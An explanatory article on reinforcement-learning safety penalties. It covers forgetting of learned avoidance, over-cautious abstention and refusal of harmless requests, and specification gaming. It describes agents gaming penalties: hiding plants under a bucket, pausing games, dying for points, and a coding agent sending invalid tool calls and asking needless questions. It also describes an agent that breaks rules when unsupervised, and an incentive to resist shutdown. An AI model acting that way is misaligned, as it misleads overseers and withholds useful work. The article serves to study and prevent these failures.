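An agent that keeps its estimates in a table is safe from this. If it never returns to the tile at the edge, nothing changes the number stored for that tile. A neural network uses the same weights for every tile, so thousands of updates from safe corridors can gradually change its estimate for the edge as well. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which means that training on new data destroys what a network learned from old data. (The name refers to how much the network loses, and the lost knowledge needn't concern a disaster.)

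Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain why storing old experience doesn't solve the problem. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they draw random samples for training. If the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps, a fall drops out after another 100,000 steps, and the agent no longer trains on that penalty. If the buffer keeps every step, falls become a shrinking share of the samples. Ten falls in ten million steps would make up only one sample in a million.

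### Agents that returned to known disasters

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained agents on three Atari games and treated one outcome in each as a catastrophe. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. A person watched each agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for the rest of training.

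For comparison, other agents were no longer blocked from causing catastrophes after the human phase, but they received a penalty for each one. In Pong the penalty was 46 points larger than the best score, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. These agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the rate didn't seem to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how many catastrophes the Pong agent attempted while the Blocker was still protecting it.

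| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0 | 0 |

There is strong evidence, though from only one game and one algorithm, that continued learning caused the relapses. Making the agent always take its most likely action removed random choices, but its attempts at catastrophic actions rose while it was still learning. They fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the network. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3.

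Freezing the network is therefore the simplest protection, but a robot with a frozen network can't adapt when someone moves the furniture. The designer also has to check the version they freeze, because they might save it when the probability is near 0.3.

Lipton and colleagues first described the problem in 2016, using a much simpler game. A player on a hill earns more per step the higher they stand, but falls off if they go too far. A deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learned to stay on the hill. With further training, it switched to always moving uphill and fell off again. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, the DQN eventually failed at a constant rate.

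### The intrinsic-fear algorithm

Lipton and colleagues gave the agent a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. They call k the fear radius. The algorithm works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe ends an episode, the agent puts the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states in a safe buffer. It never deletes the danger states, which is affordable because catastrophes are rare.
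2. After every step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
3. The agent subtracts the fear model's output F, multiplied by a fear factor λ, from the target it uses to train its own value estimates:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next state s′. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.9, the best next action has a value of 5 and λ is 10. If the fear model gives the next tile a score of 0.01, the target is 4.4. If the score is 0.8, the target is −3.5. The robot can therefore learn to turn back some way before the edge without falling again. Even if the robot hasn't fallen for ten million steps, half of every batch for the fear model still comes from the moments before a fall.

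The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to react. On Cart-Pole, a radius of 5 gave mixed results. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. The researchers then used a radius of 20 and raised the fear factor gradually from zero, because this made training with large values more stable.

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The Atari results were less clear. In Asteroids, the agents lost fewer lives and scored more than an ordinary DQN. In Seaquest, they scored more but lost lives at a similar rate, possibly because they had found a way to trade lives for points. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. This was probably because of the extra guidance early in training, since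 the ordinary DQN had not learned anything it could forget.

Subtracting fear also changes which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear model is accurate. If the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the new policy loses at most λε in average reward per step, where λ is the fear factor. When ε is 1%, this limit is 0.005 for the fear factor of 0.5 used in the Atari games and 0.4 for the factor of 40 used on the hill. The guarantee is weak if the robot's dock stands beside the stairwell, because the best policy then has to enter the danger zone on every trip.

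The fear model is also likely to overestimate danger. Suppose one state in 1,000 belongs in the danger buffer, and a corridor tile leads to a fall on 1% of visits. Because half of each batch comes from the danger buffer, a perfectly trained fear model would give that tile a score of about 0.91. Some of the danger states may also date from the start of training, when the robot fell because it was moving at random. A skilled robot could cross the same tiles safely, but those states are still labeled as dangerous. Both effects can make the robot avoid more of the building than it needs to.

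### Replaying failures and storing them elsewhere

A simpler remedy is to sample catastrophic states more often from the replay buffer, so that the agent trains more on its old failures. Lipton and colleagues tried this, but it did no better than an ordinary DQN.

Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, trained a simulated car that earned 1 for reaching a target and lost 1 for hitting a wall or another vehicle. It still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps. They replayed whole situations by storing the starting position of every episode that ended badly and beginning some later episodes from those positions. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

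Average reward is a poor measure of the replay's effect, because fewer arrivals could have offset a drop in crashes. Ferguson and Law suspected forgetting but did not test for it, and the car's sensors were noisy enough to cause some crashes on their own. Ferguson and Law call their replay naive and think a better version might work. Other researchers have since modelled replay on traumatic memories.

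A designer can also store a record of what to avoid outside the policy network. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, 2022) describes a shield that records each catastrophic action and the state it was taken in, then blocks the agent from repeating that action in that state. Several agents can share the record, so when one robot falls, the shield can stop the others from making the same mistake. To be useful to a robot with a camera, the shield has to recognise similar situations as well as identical ones.

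The Blocker does this with a neural network. In Pong it stopped every catastrophe, even for an agent that had been rewarded for causing them. But in Road Runner, an agent found a way to gain points by dying that an early version of the Blocker missed.

Collecting examples of danger takes much less time before the agent becomes good at avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues needed 120 examples of catastrophes for Pong. The untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames, so the labelling took about four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes, its attempts would have been about 100,000 frames apart, and they estimate that the labelling would have taken 110 days.

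### Forgetting in current agents

Newer reinforcement-learning algorithms can still lose a learned avoidance, especially when the task changes. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeated the sequence. A coffee mug stood in the way throughout, and tipping it incurred a cost. With CPO, which is meant to stay close to its cost limit throughout training, the cost rose sharply when the arm moved from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The cost rose again when the arm later returned to the button.

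The researchers compared CPO with their own algorithm, Safe EWC, which subtracts the cost from the reward and, after each task, penalises changes to the network weights that mattered most for that task. Safe EWC avoided the jumps in cost but completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. The method with the lowest cost completed only 1%. An arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug, so Safe EWC's low cost may not mean that it retained the avoidance.

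Language models can lose safety behaviour in a similar way. After a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, someone else may fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples. If those examples contain no harmful requests, they do not reinforce refusal.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two small open models in turn on programming, German summaries and science questions. In all six possible orders, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before. Llama-3-8B's compliance rate rose from 5.8% to between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order.

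They then mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. In one version, the model trained on the correct responses to these examples, mostly refusals. In another, it was trained only to keep its outputs on them close to the original model's. The table gives averages over three of the orders. The harmless requests resembled harmful ones.

| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful requests obeyed | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests obeyed | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
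|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| With correct responses | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Matching the original model | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Replaying correct responses worked far better for these models than replaying failures did for the simulated car, but it also made the models overcautious. Matching the original model had fewer side effects and suits a model that was safe to begin with, but in Mistral-7B it mostly preserved a tendency to comply with harmful requests. All these methods produced similar scores on the three tasks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the difference.

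The form of the refusal may matter too. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that a model learns a stock refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps. They suggest that such refusals are easy to overwrite because they have little connection to the request. Training a Mistral model on responses that explained the harm reduced its rate of harmful answers to 10.5%. Further fine-tuning removed most of this protection, raising the rate to 70.1%, though the rates for the other kinds of safety response they tried were higher, at 73% to 87%.

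Other kinds of later training seem to do less damage. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points after this training, but rose by 25 points in models fine-tuned on worked examples. Not every model trained by reinforcement learning improved. On the largest set of harmful prompts, one 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

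Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested models that use simulated tools, such as one for updating a patient's medication. Safety here meant handling legitimate requests carefully, for instance by asking for a missing dose instead of guessing it. Plaut trained four models for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gain remained. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may simply have been weak. By contrast, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that training models to carry out agent tasks made them more likely to perform harmful ones.

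Freezing a language model's weights may not preserve a learned avoidance if the model also keeps a memory of past work. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 study, reports that its agents became less safe as they accumulated experience in memory, even though the model was not trained further.

### Testing whether avoidance lasts

A test that stops when the robot stops falling can't detect forgetting. The designer has to continue training well past that point, in a simulator or with a block that counts attempted falls and prevents them. One way to do this is:

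1. Train the robot until it has stopped falling, and save a frozen copy.
2. Continue training with the penalty still in place, at least until the replay buffer no longer contains a fall. Save further copies at regular intervals.
3. Test every copy with learning switched off, starting some trips near the stairwell and others elsewhere. Record the attempted falls, the probability of driving over the edge, and how often the robot reaches its dock.
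4. Change the task, for example by moving the dock, and repeat the test from the first trip after the change.

The test trips must stay out of the training data, because training on them would teach the robot about the danger again. The frozen copy shows how many attempts to expect without further learning. Testing many copies matters because the probability of a fatal action can range from tiny to large across them.

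The designer can adapt Plaut's measure of persistence to summarise the result. Suppose a robot trained without a penalty attempts a fall on 30% of test trips. The penalised robot does so on 1% of trips when it first learns to avoid the stairwell and on 6% after further training. It has kept (30 − 6)/(30 − 1), or about 83%, of the original improvement. But its attempt rate has risen sixfold, so the designer should report the raw rates as well.

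The test also has to be long enough. At the Pong agent's rate of 0.012 attempts per episode, a 20-episode test would contain no attempts about 79% of the time. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that ordinary random testing can't give the necessary guarantees when failures are extremely rare. Starting trips near the stairwell helps reveal a relapse, but it doesn't show how often the robot would fall in normal use. Even 3,000 ordinary trips without a fall would be consistent with a true rate of about one fall in 1,000 trips.

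## Checking for inaction and for avoided regions

A robot with no falls in its log may have stopped crossing the room, or it may have stopped entering just one part of the building. Region avoidance means staying out of far more of the environment than the danger requires, for example avoiding the whole west wing because of one staircase.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an attempt at a task earns R if it succeeds and incurs a penalty C if it fails, which happens with probability p. Doing nothing earns 0. On average an attempt earns R(1 − p) − pC, so acting pays only if

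C < R(1 − p)/p

The table applies this rule to a task with a reward of 1.

| Failure probability | Highest penalty at which acting pays | Average result of an attempt with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.3 | −14.3 |
| 0.10 | 9 | −4.1 |
| 0.02 | 49 | −0.02 |
| 0.01 | 99 | +0.49 |

A penalty of 50 therefore suits a skilled agent that fails once in 100 attempts, but a novice that fails on 30% of attempts scores higher by not trying. Trying would raise the novice's score only if it failed less than once in 51 attempts, and it can't become that reliable without practice.

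The rule sets a maximum penalty, whereas the bounds that stop an agent from taking a dangerous short cut set a minimum. If the task has a completely safe solution, the maximum applies only while the agent is still looking for that solution and sometimes fails.

Penalizing inaction raises the ceiling on the fall penalty, above which the agent does better by doing nothing. If doing nothing loses 0.5 points, the novice's ceiling rises from 2.3 to 4. But a penalty for time can also make it worthwhile for the agent to end the episode by falling down the stairs.

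### Why an agent may do nothing

Inaction may be the best policy under the designer's reward. In that case more training won't help, and the designer has to change the reward or the penalty. The agent may also have stopped exploring before it found a better policy, or it may overestimate the penalty for acting. These two problems often occur together, because an agent that overestimates the penalty tends to avoid acting and so gets little experience that could correct its estimate.

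In a small task, a designer can check whether the reward is causing unwanted behavior by calculating the best policy and comparing it with the learned one. Watching the agent might not be enough to tell. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching tool, gives an example with a goal eight steps away and a pit four steps away. When the pit carries a positive reward, going there becomes the best policy only if that reward exceeds about 7.8. With a smaller reward, going to the pit was worth about 4.0 from the start and going to the goal was worth 6.38, but the agent still learned to go to the pit. The pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent rarely discovered the goal.

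Nobody can calculate the best policy for most large tasks, but a designer can compare the return of a competent policy, such as a hand-written controller or a person steering with a joystick, with the return of doing nothing. If doing nothing earns more, the problem is probably in the reward. If the competent policy earns more, the agent has probably failed to learn, unless it lacks a sensor or some knowledge that the competent policy relies on.

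### Giving up before the skill arrives

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the break-even rule by training a small language model on grade-school maths problems. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and it lost points for a wrong answer. At the start of training, 70.1% of its attempts were correct, which puts the ceiling on the penalty at 2.34 points. The table shows how often the model still answered new problems after 100 training steps.

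| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 97–99% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 1% or less |

The penalty of 2.9 was above the initial ceiling, but the model kept answering because its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps. With a penalty of 9.4, the model stopped answering when its accuracy had reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other. The designer therefore has to apply the rule to the agent's current failure rate, and a penalty slightly above the ceiling may be harmless if the agent improves quickly. The two middle penalties had only one run each.

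*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a maze. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time, and a fixed reward c for retreating to a safe square nearby. Trying for the goal has a higher expected reward than retreating only if the chance of success is above c. With c at 0.4, agents trained with two standard algorithms retreated every time after a few updates. When the researchers varied c for one of the algorithms, the agent learned to always retreat at every value they tried from 0.3 upwards. At 0.2 it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 it stopped using the safe square. Every maze had a solution, so always retreating was far from the best policy an agent could have learned.

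Arora and colleagues trace the collapse to the size of the updates. As an agent becomes nearly certain to retreat, its updates shrink in proportion to the probability left for everything else, so it recovers very slowly. Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced a language model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9%. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower than with a reward for correct answers alone. The method needs an occasional success to learn from, so it can't help an agent that never reaches the goal.

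The designer can also raise the penalty in stages. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend training under a generous reward until the agent's success rate is high enough for the harsher one. They tested this on logic problems in which the model could collect a guaranteed payoff for an unproved claim, or try for a larger one by giving an honest answer that a program could check. Models that started under the harsher reward fell to 4–15% honest answers and recovered only to 20–47%. Models that started under the generous reward stayed at 67% or above. The same calculation applies to a robot that can either wait or attempt a crossing, but the robot would fall more often during the generous stage, so that stage should be run in a simulator.

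### When caution spreads to easy questions

In the maths experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 9.4 also stopped answering problems that it had solved in all eight of its earlier attempts. Answering most of these would probably have increased its total reward, so answering nothing was not the best policy under that penalty.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that penalties on hard questions can lower a model's general tendency to answer, including on questions it knows, because the model doesn't decide separately for each question whether to answer. Once it hardly ever answers, it receives almost no rewards that could reverse the change. Developers often add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this pull fades along with the reward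 signal.

Researchers trained a small model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on 500 separate questions that the model knew well. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, as a control, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the penalties on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones, at least when it has to choose between answering and abstaining with its first word, as it did here.

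The model's average reward rose towards zero during the collapse, because a silent model loses no points. A developer who watched only the average reward would have thought the model was steadily improving.

Che and colleagues suggest making the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, then withholding low-confidence answers once it is in use. With this method, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose too. But they read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so confidence stated in words might work less well.

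Some inactive models recover without a remedy. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a model on logic puzzles with penalties from 0 to 20. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on everything. Che and colleagues saw a larger model, in a single run, stay almost silent for about 6,000 steps and then start answering again. A designer who finds an inactive agent early in training can't know whether it will recover.

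Frequent abstention can also be the right response to a penalty. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an "abstention trap" in models that earn 1 for a correct answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and get 0 for abstaining. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions. The last column, correct answers minus wrong ones, is the average reward per 100 questions under that scheme.

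| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| No penalty for errors | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Penalty of 1 for errors | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

The penalised model abstained on 53.6% of the questions, but it earned more under its own reward than the model that always answered. KARL does a little better by delaying most of the pressure to abstain. For part of the data in its first stage, wrong answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so questions there that the model always gets wrong don't train it to abstain. KARL abstained on 40.6% of the questions, and the 13-point difference is a better measure of the penalised model's excess caution than the full 53.6%. A developer who considers even KARL's rate too high should lower the penalty.

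### An agent that takes neither path

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid called GuardedMaze, where two paths lead to a goal. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 10% or 15% of episodes. The long path always has a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5.

The short path has an average cost of 3.8 or 4.7, depending on how often the guard appears, so it meets a limit on expected cost. An ordinary constrained agent took the short path in every run. WCSAC, a risk-averse algorithm, applies the limit to the average of the worst 5% of episodes, in which the short path's cost is 20. It should therefore choose the long path, but it did so in six of ten runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time and in three of ten when the guard appeared 10% of the time. An agent that failed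 to find the long path could take neither path.

Staying away was not the best policy under the reward. The agent loses 1 point on each of its first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal, so it scores higher by taking the long path. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent didn't explore that path enough because it overestimated the penalty for taking it.

Their remedy, ORAC, trains several cost estimators and explores using a deliberately low estimate wherever they disagree. Suppose two estimators put the cost of the long path at 4 and 8. Their average, 6, is over the limit. Their standard deviation is 2, and in this maze ORAC subtracts twice that from the average, so it explores as if the cost were 2. It also uses a high estimate of the reward. The policy the agent finally learns keeps the cautious cost estimate. With ORAC, the agent found the long path in all ten runs at the higher guard probability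 and in eight of ten at the lower one.

The improvement supports the paper's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the optimistic reward estimate may also have helped. ORAC is meant to produce a safe final policy but doesn't guarantee safety during training.

### Penalties with no good setting

Adjusting a penalty may not be enough to make an agent both useful and safe. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained in SafeLife, a grid game where agents can disturb patterns of living cells. The experimenters penalized these side effects and tried a range of penalty weights on three tasks.

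In the first task, agents had to create new patterns without damaging existing ones. The experimenters scored each trained agent as follows:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, and every trained agent scored lower. Some earned a moderately high reward and others had few side effects, but none achieved both. The formula penalizes side effects heavily, so a designer who cared less about them might rank some of the trained agents above one that does nothing.

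When the task was to remove patterns, penalty weights up to about 0.35 made little difference. Side effects fell to nearly zero only above that weight, where the agents' performance also dropped quickly. No weight gave both good performance and few side effects. The break-even rule predicts this abrupt change if an agent can't tell harmful removals from harmless ones.

In the navigation task, agents could reach the exit through fragile patterns or through robust ones that soon recovered. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but the agents did not reliably learn to prefer the robust patterns at any setting; they needed a better way to recognise what to avoid.

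Several small penalties can also add up to one that is too large. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a very small language model to write social media posts. Positive rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The penalties were 0.2 to 0.3 for copying the prompt, 0.1 for posts too similar to one another, 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition within a post, 0.2 for certain patterns and 0.2 for an empty reply. The model began to copy its prompt, then its general instructions, then other familiar text. Copying was also penalised, but an original post risked several penalties at once.

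Krishnan and Evans report inconsistent penalty totals. The penalties they list add up to between 0.85 and 1.0. In one place they give the initial maximum as 0.85, but in another they give it as 2.8, with 0.85 as the maximum after they reduced the penalties. They recommend keeping the combined penalties below half of the typical positive reward, a limit of at most 0.4, so even their reduced total breaks this rule. They also changed the wording of the instructions and report no controlled comparison. The case is a reason to add up penalties that can apply together, but it doesn't establish a safe ratio of penalties to reward.

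### Checks for inaction and region avoidance

The simplest check is to run an agent that does nothing and compare it with the trained agent on both the training reward and the measure that will decide whether the trained agent is good enough to use. This baseline can expose recklessness as well as inaction. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading language models of 2025 that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models still typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and as the stated penalty rose, they soon scored worse than a model that always abstained would have.

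Reports of violations should also give the number of tasks completed. A robot that completes 40 of 1,000 trips with no falls is less useful than one that completes 950 with one fall, and it may be no more skilled at avoiding the stairwell. For a language model, reports should give refusals of harmless requests alongside compliance with harmful ones. Reports should also give separate figures for easy and hard tasks. If two-thirds of the tasks are easy, an overall abstention rate of 38% could come from an agent that skips 10% of the easy ones and 95% of the hard ones, or from one that skips 38% of both.

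The designer can map avoided regions by counting how often the robot enters each tile during test trips to destinations in every part of the building, then marking the safe tiles it never enters. Some of these tiles may not be on a route to any destination. If the robot also fails to reach destinations beyond them, someone can drive it through the area, with a block in place, and compare the cost it incurs with the cost it predicted. A predicted cost of 8 on a route where the actual cost is always 4 would suggest that the robot overestimates the cost.

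It also helps to train the agent twice at each of several penalty sizes, once from scratch and once from a policy that can already do the task. If only the agent trained from scratch becomes inactive, the penalty is probably too high for an untrained agent but acceptable for a skilled one. If both become inactive, the penalty may be too high for any agent the designer can train.

The training algorithm can hide the effect of changing the penalty. Some algorithms take a group of attempts at the same task, subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model abstains in seven of eight attempts and answers wrongly in the other. The wrong answer gets a training signal of about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that once answers become rare, the chosen penalty stops mattering and the model learns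 as if it were 1. A designer who sees no difference between penalties should check for this before concluding that the agent is insensitive to them.

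## Checking whether the agent games the penalty

A robot may still be falling even if it visits every part of the building, reaches its dock on every trip and has no falls in its log. If the fall sensor is a switch that trips only when the robot lands on its side, a robot that bounces down the stairs upright takes the same battering without a penalty.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without producing the intended result. They had collected about 60 examples by then. They attribute this behaviour to how the designer specified the task, not to the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

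### Penalties that never register

A well-known early case involves playfun, a 2013 search program, not a trained agent, that plays old Nintendo games. A companion program first analysed a recording of a person playing and picked out numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise, such as the score. Playfun then tried many sequences of button presses and kept the best, counting rises in those numbers as gains and falls as losses.

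In Tetris, placing a piece immediately earns a few points, so playfun stacked the pieces quickly and badly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. Suppose placing a piece is worth 1 and the end of the game lowers the remembered numbers by 100. If there is room for only one more piece, playing on gives −99 and pausing gives 0. In Bubble Bobble, playfun paused for about a thousand frames until its random search found a plan that worked. Pausing may have scored slightly above zero there, because counters such as the position in the music kept rising.

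Trained agents can learn similar tricks. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated garden in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. One tile holds a bucket that the agent can put over its head, which makes every plant look watered. If there are ten plants and watering keeps nine of them wet on average, the agent gets a reward of 9 per step by watering and 10 by wearing the bucket. Both of the tested algorithms learned to use the bucket. In another task, both learned to break a rule only when the supervisor was absent.

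*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a comparable case in a commercial coding agent. The company Cursor trains its model Composer on the reactions of real users. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file. The developers originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Failed attempts with valid calls drew a negative reward, which made them less likely, while attempts with invalid calls went unpenalized. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

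### Taking a small loss for a larger gain

An agent may also incur a penalty because the alternative is worse. One example is the robot that throws itself down the stairs to stop receiving a penalty at every time step. In the Atari game Road Runner, agents have lost lives on purpose because it earned them more points.

In Road Runner, the player collects points while running from a coyote. Saunders and colleagues describe a "Score Exploit" that agents were already known to discover. An agent that dies at a precise moment on the first level repeats part of that level and earns more than it would on the unfamiliar second level. If, for example, the repeated stretch is worth 1,000 points and clumsy play on level two would earn 200 in the same time, dying earns the agent 800 more points than carrying on. An agent that mastered level two might do better still, but it would first have to give up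 the easy points for a long time.

In this example, any penalty above 800 would make dying a bad choice, as long as the agent receives it. Saunders and colleagues added their learned Blocker and penalised the agent whenever the Blocker prevented a fatal move. Deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new version of the exploit, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker probably failed to recognise these deaths because they looked unlike its training examples. The agent received no penalty for deaths the Blocker missed, so a larger penalty would not have helped.

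The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The agent still died occasionally, but its death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), language models that get partial credit for intermediate steps also often collect easy points by repeating the early ones. For a calculus problem, the paper subtracts 0.3 from a response that goes in circles without reaching the right answer, and 0.5 from one that lacks a final answer in the required format. It also stops the total from going below zero, which weakens both penalties. A response with no final answer and partial credit of 0.5 or less already scores zero, so the penalty for going in circles doesn't lower its score. In a response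 that does give a final answer, repetition still raises the score if it adds more than 0.3 in partial credit.

Composer learned to avoid the penalty for bad edits by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. If a good edit earns 1 and a bad one loses 1, asking is the better choice under the break-even rule whenever the chance of a good edit is below one half. The user then has a question to answer and no working code. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward.

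### Undoing the useful work

Some penalties cover any unnecessary change to the environment, because a designer can't list everything a robot might break. The agent loses points in proportion to the difference between the present state and a baseline, which is often the state that would exist if it had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show how such a penalty can lead an agent to undo its own achievement, which they call offsetting.

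In one test, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty for it on every step. The agent therefore scores highest by taking the vase off, collecting the 50 points and putting the vase back on the belt to break.

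The table shows a simplified version in which the vase stays off the belt for 16 steps if the agent leaves it there, or 4 steps if the agent puts it back.

| Reward and penalty | Do nothing | Save the vase | Save it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 once; lose 2 per step off the belt | 0 | 18 | 42 |
| 50 once; lose 2 for each move of the vase | 0 | 48 | 46 |
| 3 per step off the belt; lose 2 per step | 0 | 16 | 4 |
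| 1 per step off the belt; lose 2 per step | 0 | −16 | −4 |

Lowering the penalty weight doesn't stop the offsetting in the first row. At any weight above zero, the agent avoids 12 steps of penalty by putting the vase back, and it loses no reward. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best for each type of penalty. With several types, the agent still put the vase back every time, while an agent with no penalty almost always left the vase safe.

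The second row shows their remedy, which compares the present state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on just its last step, so it penalizes the agent only once for each change. All the penalties they tested performed well on the vase task with this baseline. However, the method has to predict delayed effects, because a vase that an agent drops from a tall building is still intact one step later.

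Even with such predictions, the remedy removes some offsetting that designers want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Shutting the door takes an extra step and does not reduce that penalty, so the agent leaves the door open.

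They suggest going back to comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, and rewarding the state that the task is meant to bring about. The third row shows this setup, with the agent earning points for as long as the vase is off the belt. The fourth row shows that the reward per step also has to exceed the penalty per step, or the agent won't save the vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) raises two further objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the rewarded state. The agent also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it keeps earning reward after the task is finished.

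### Moving to a form without a penalty

A penalty for one kind of bad behaviour does not cover similar kinds. This matters for language models because they can do the same thing in many different words.

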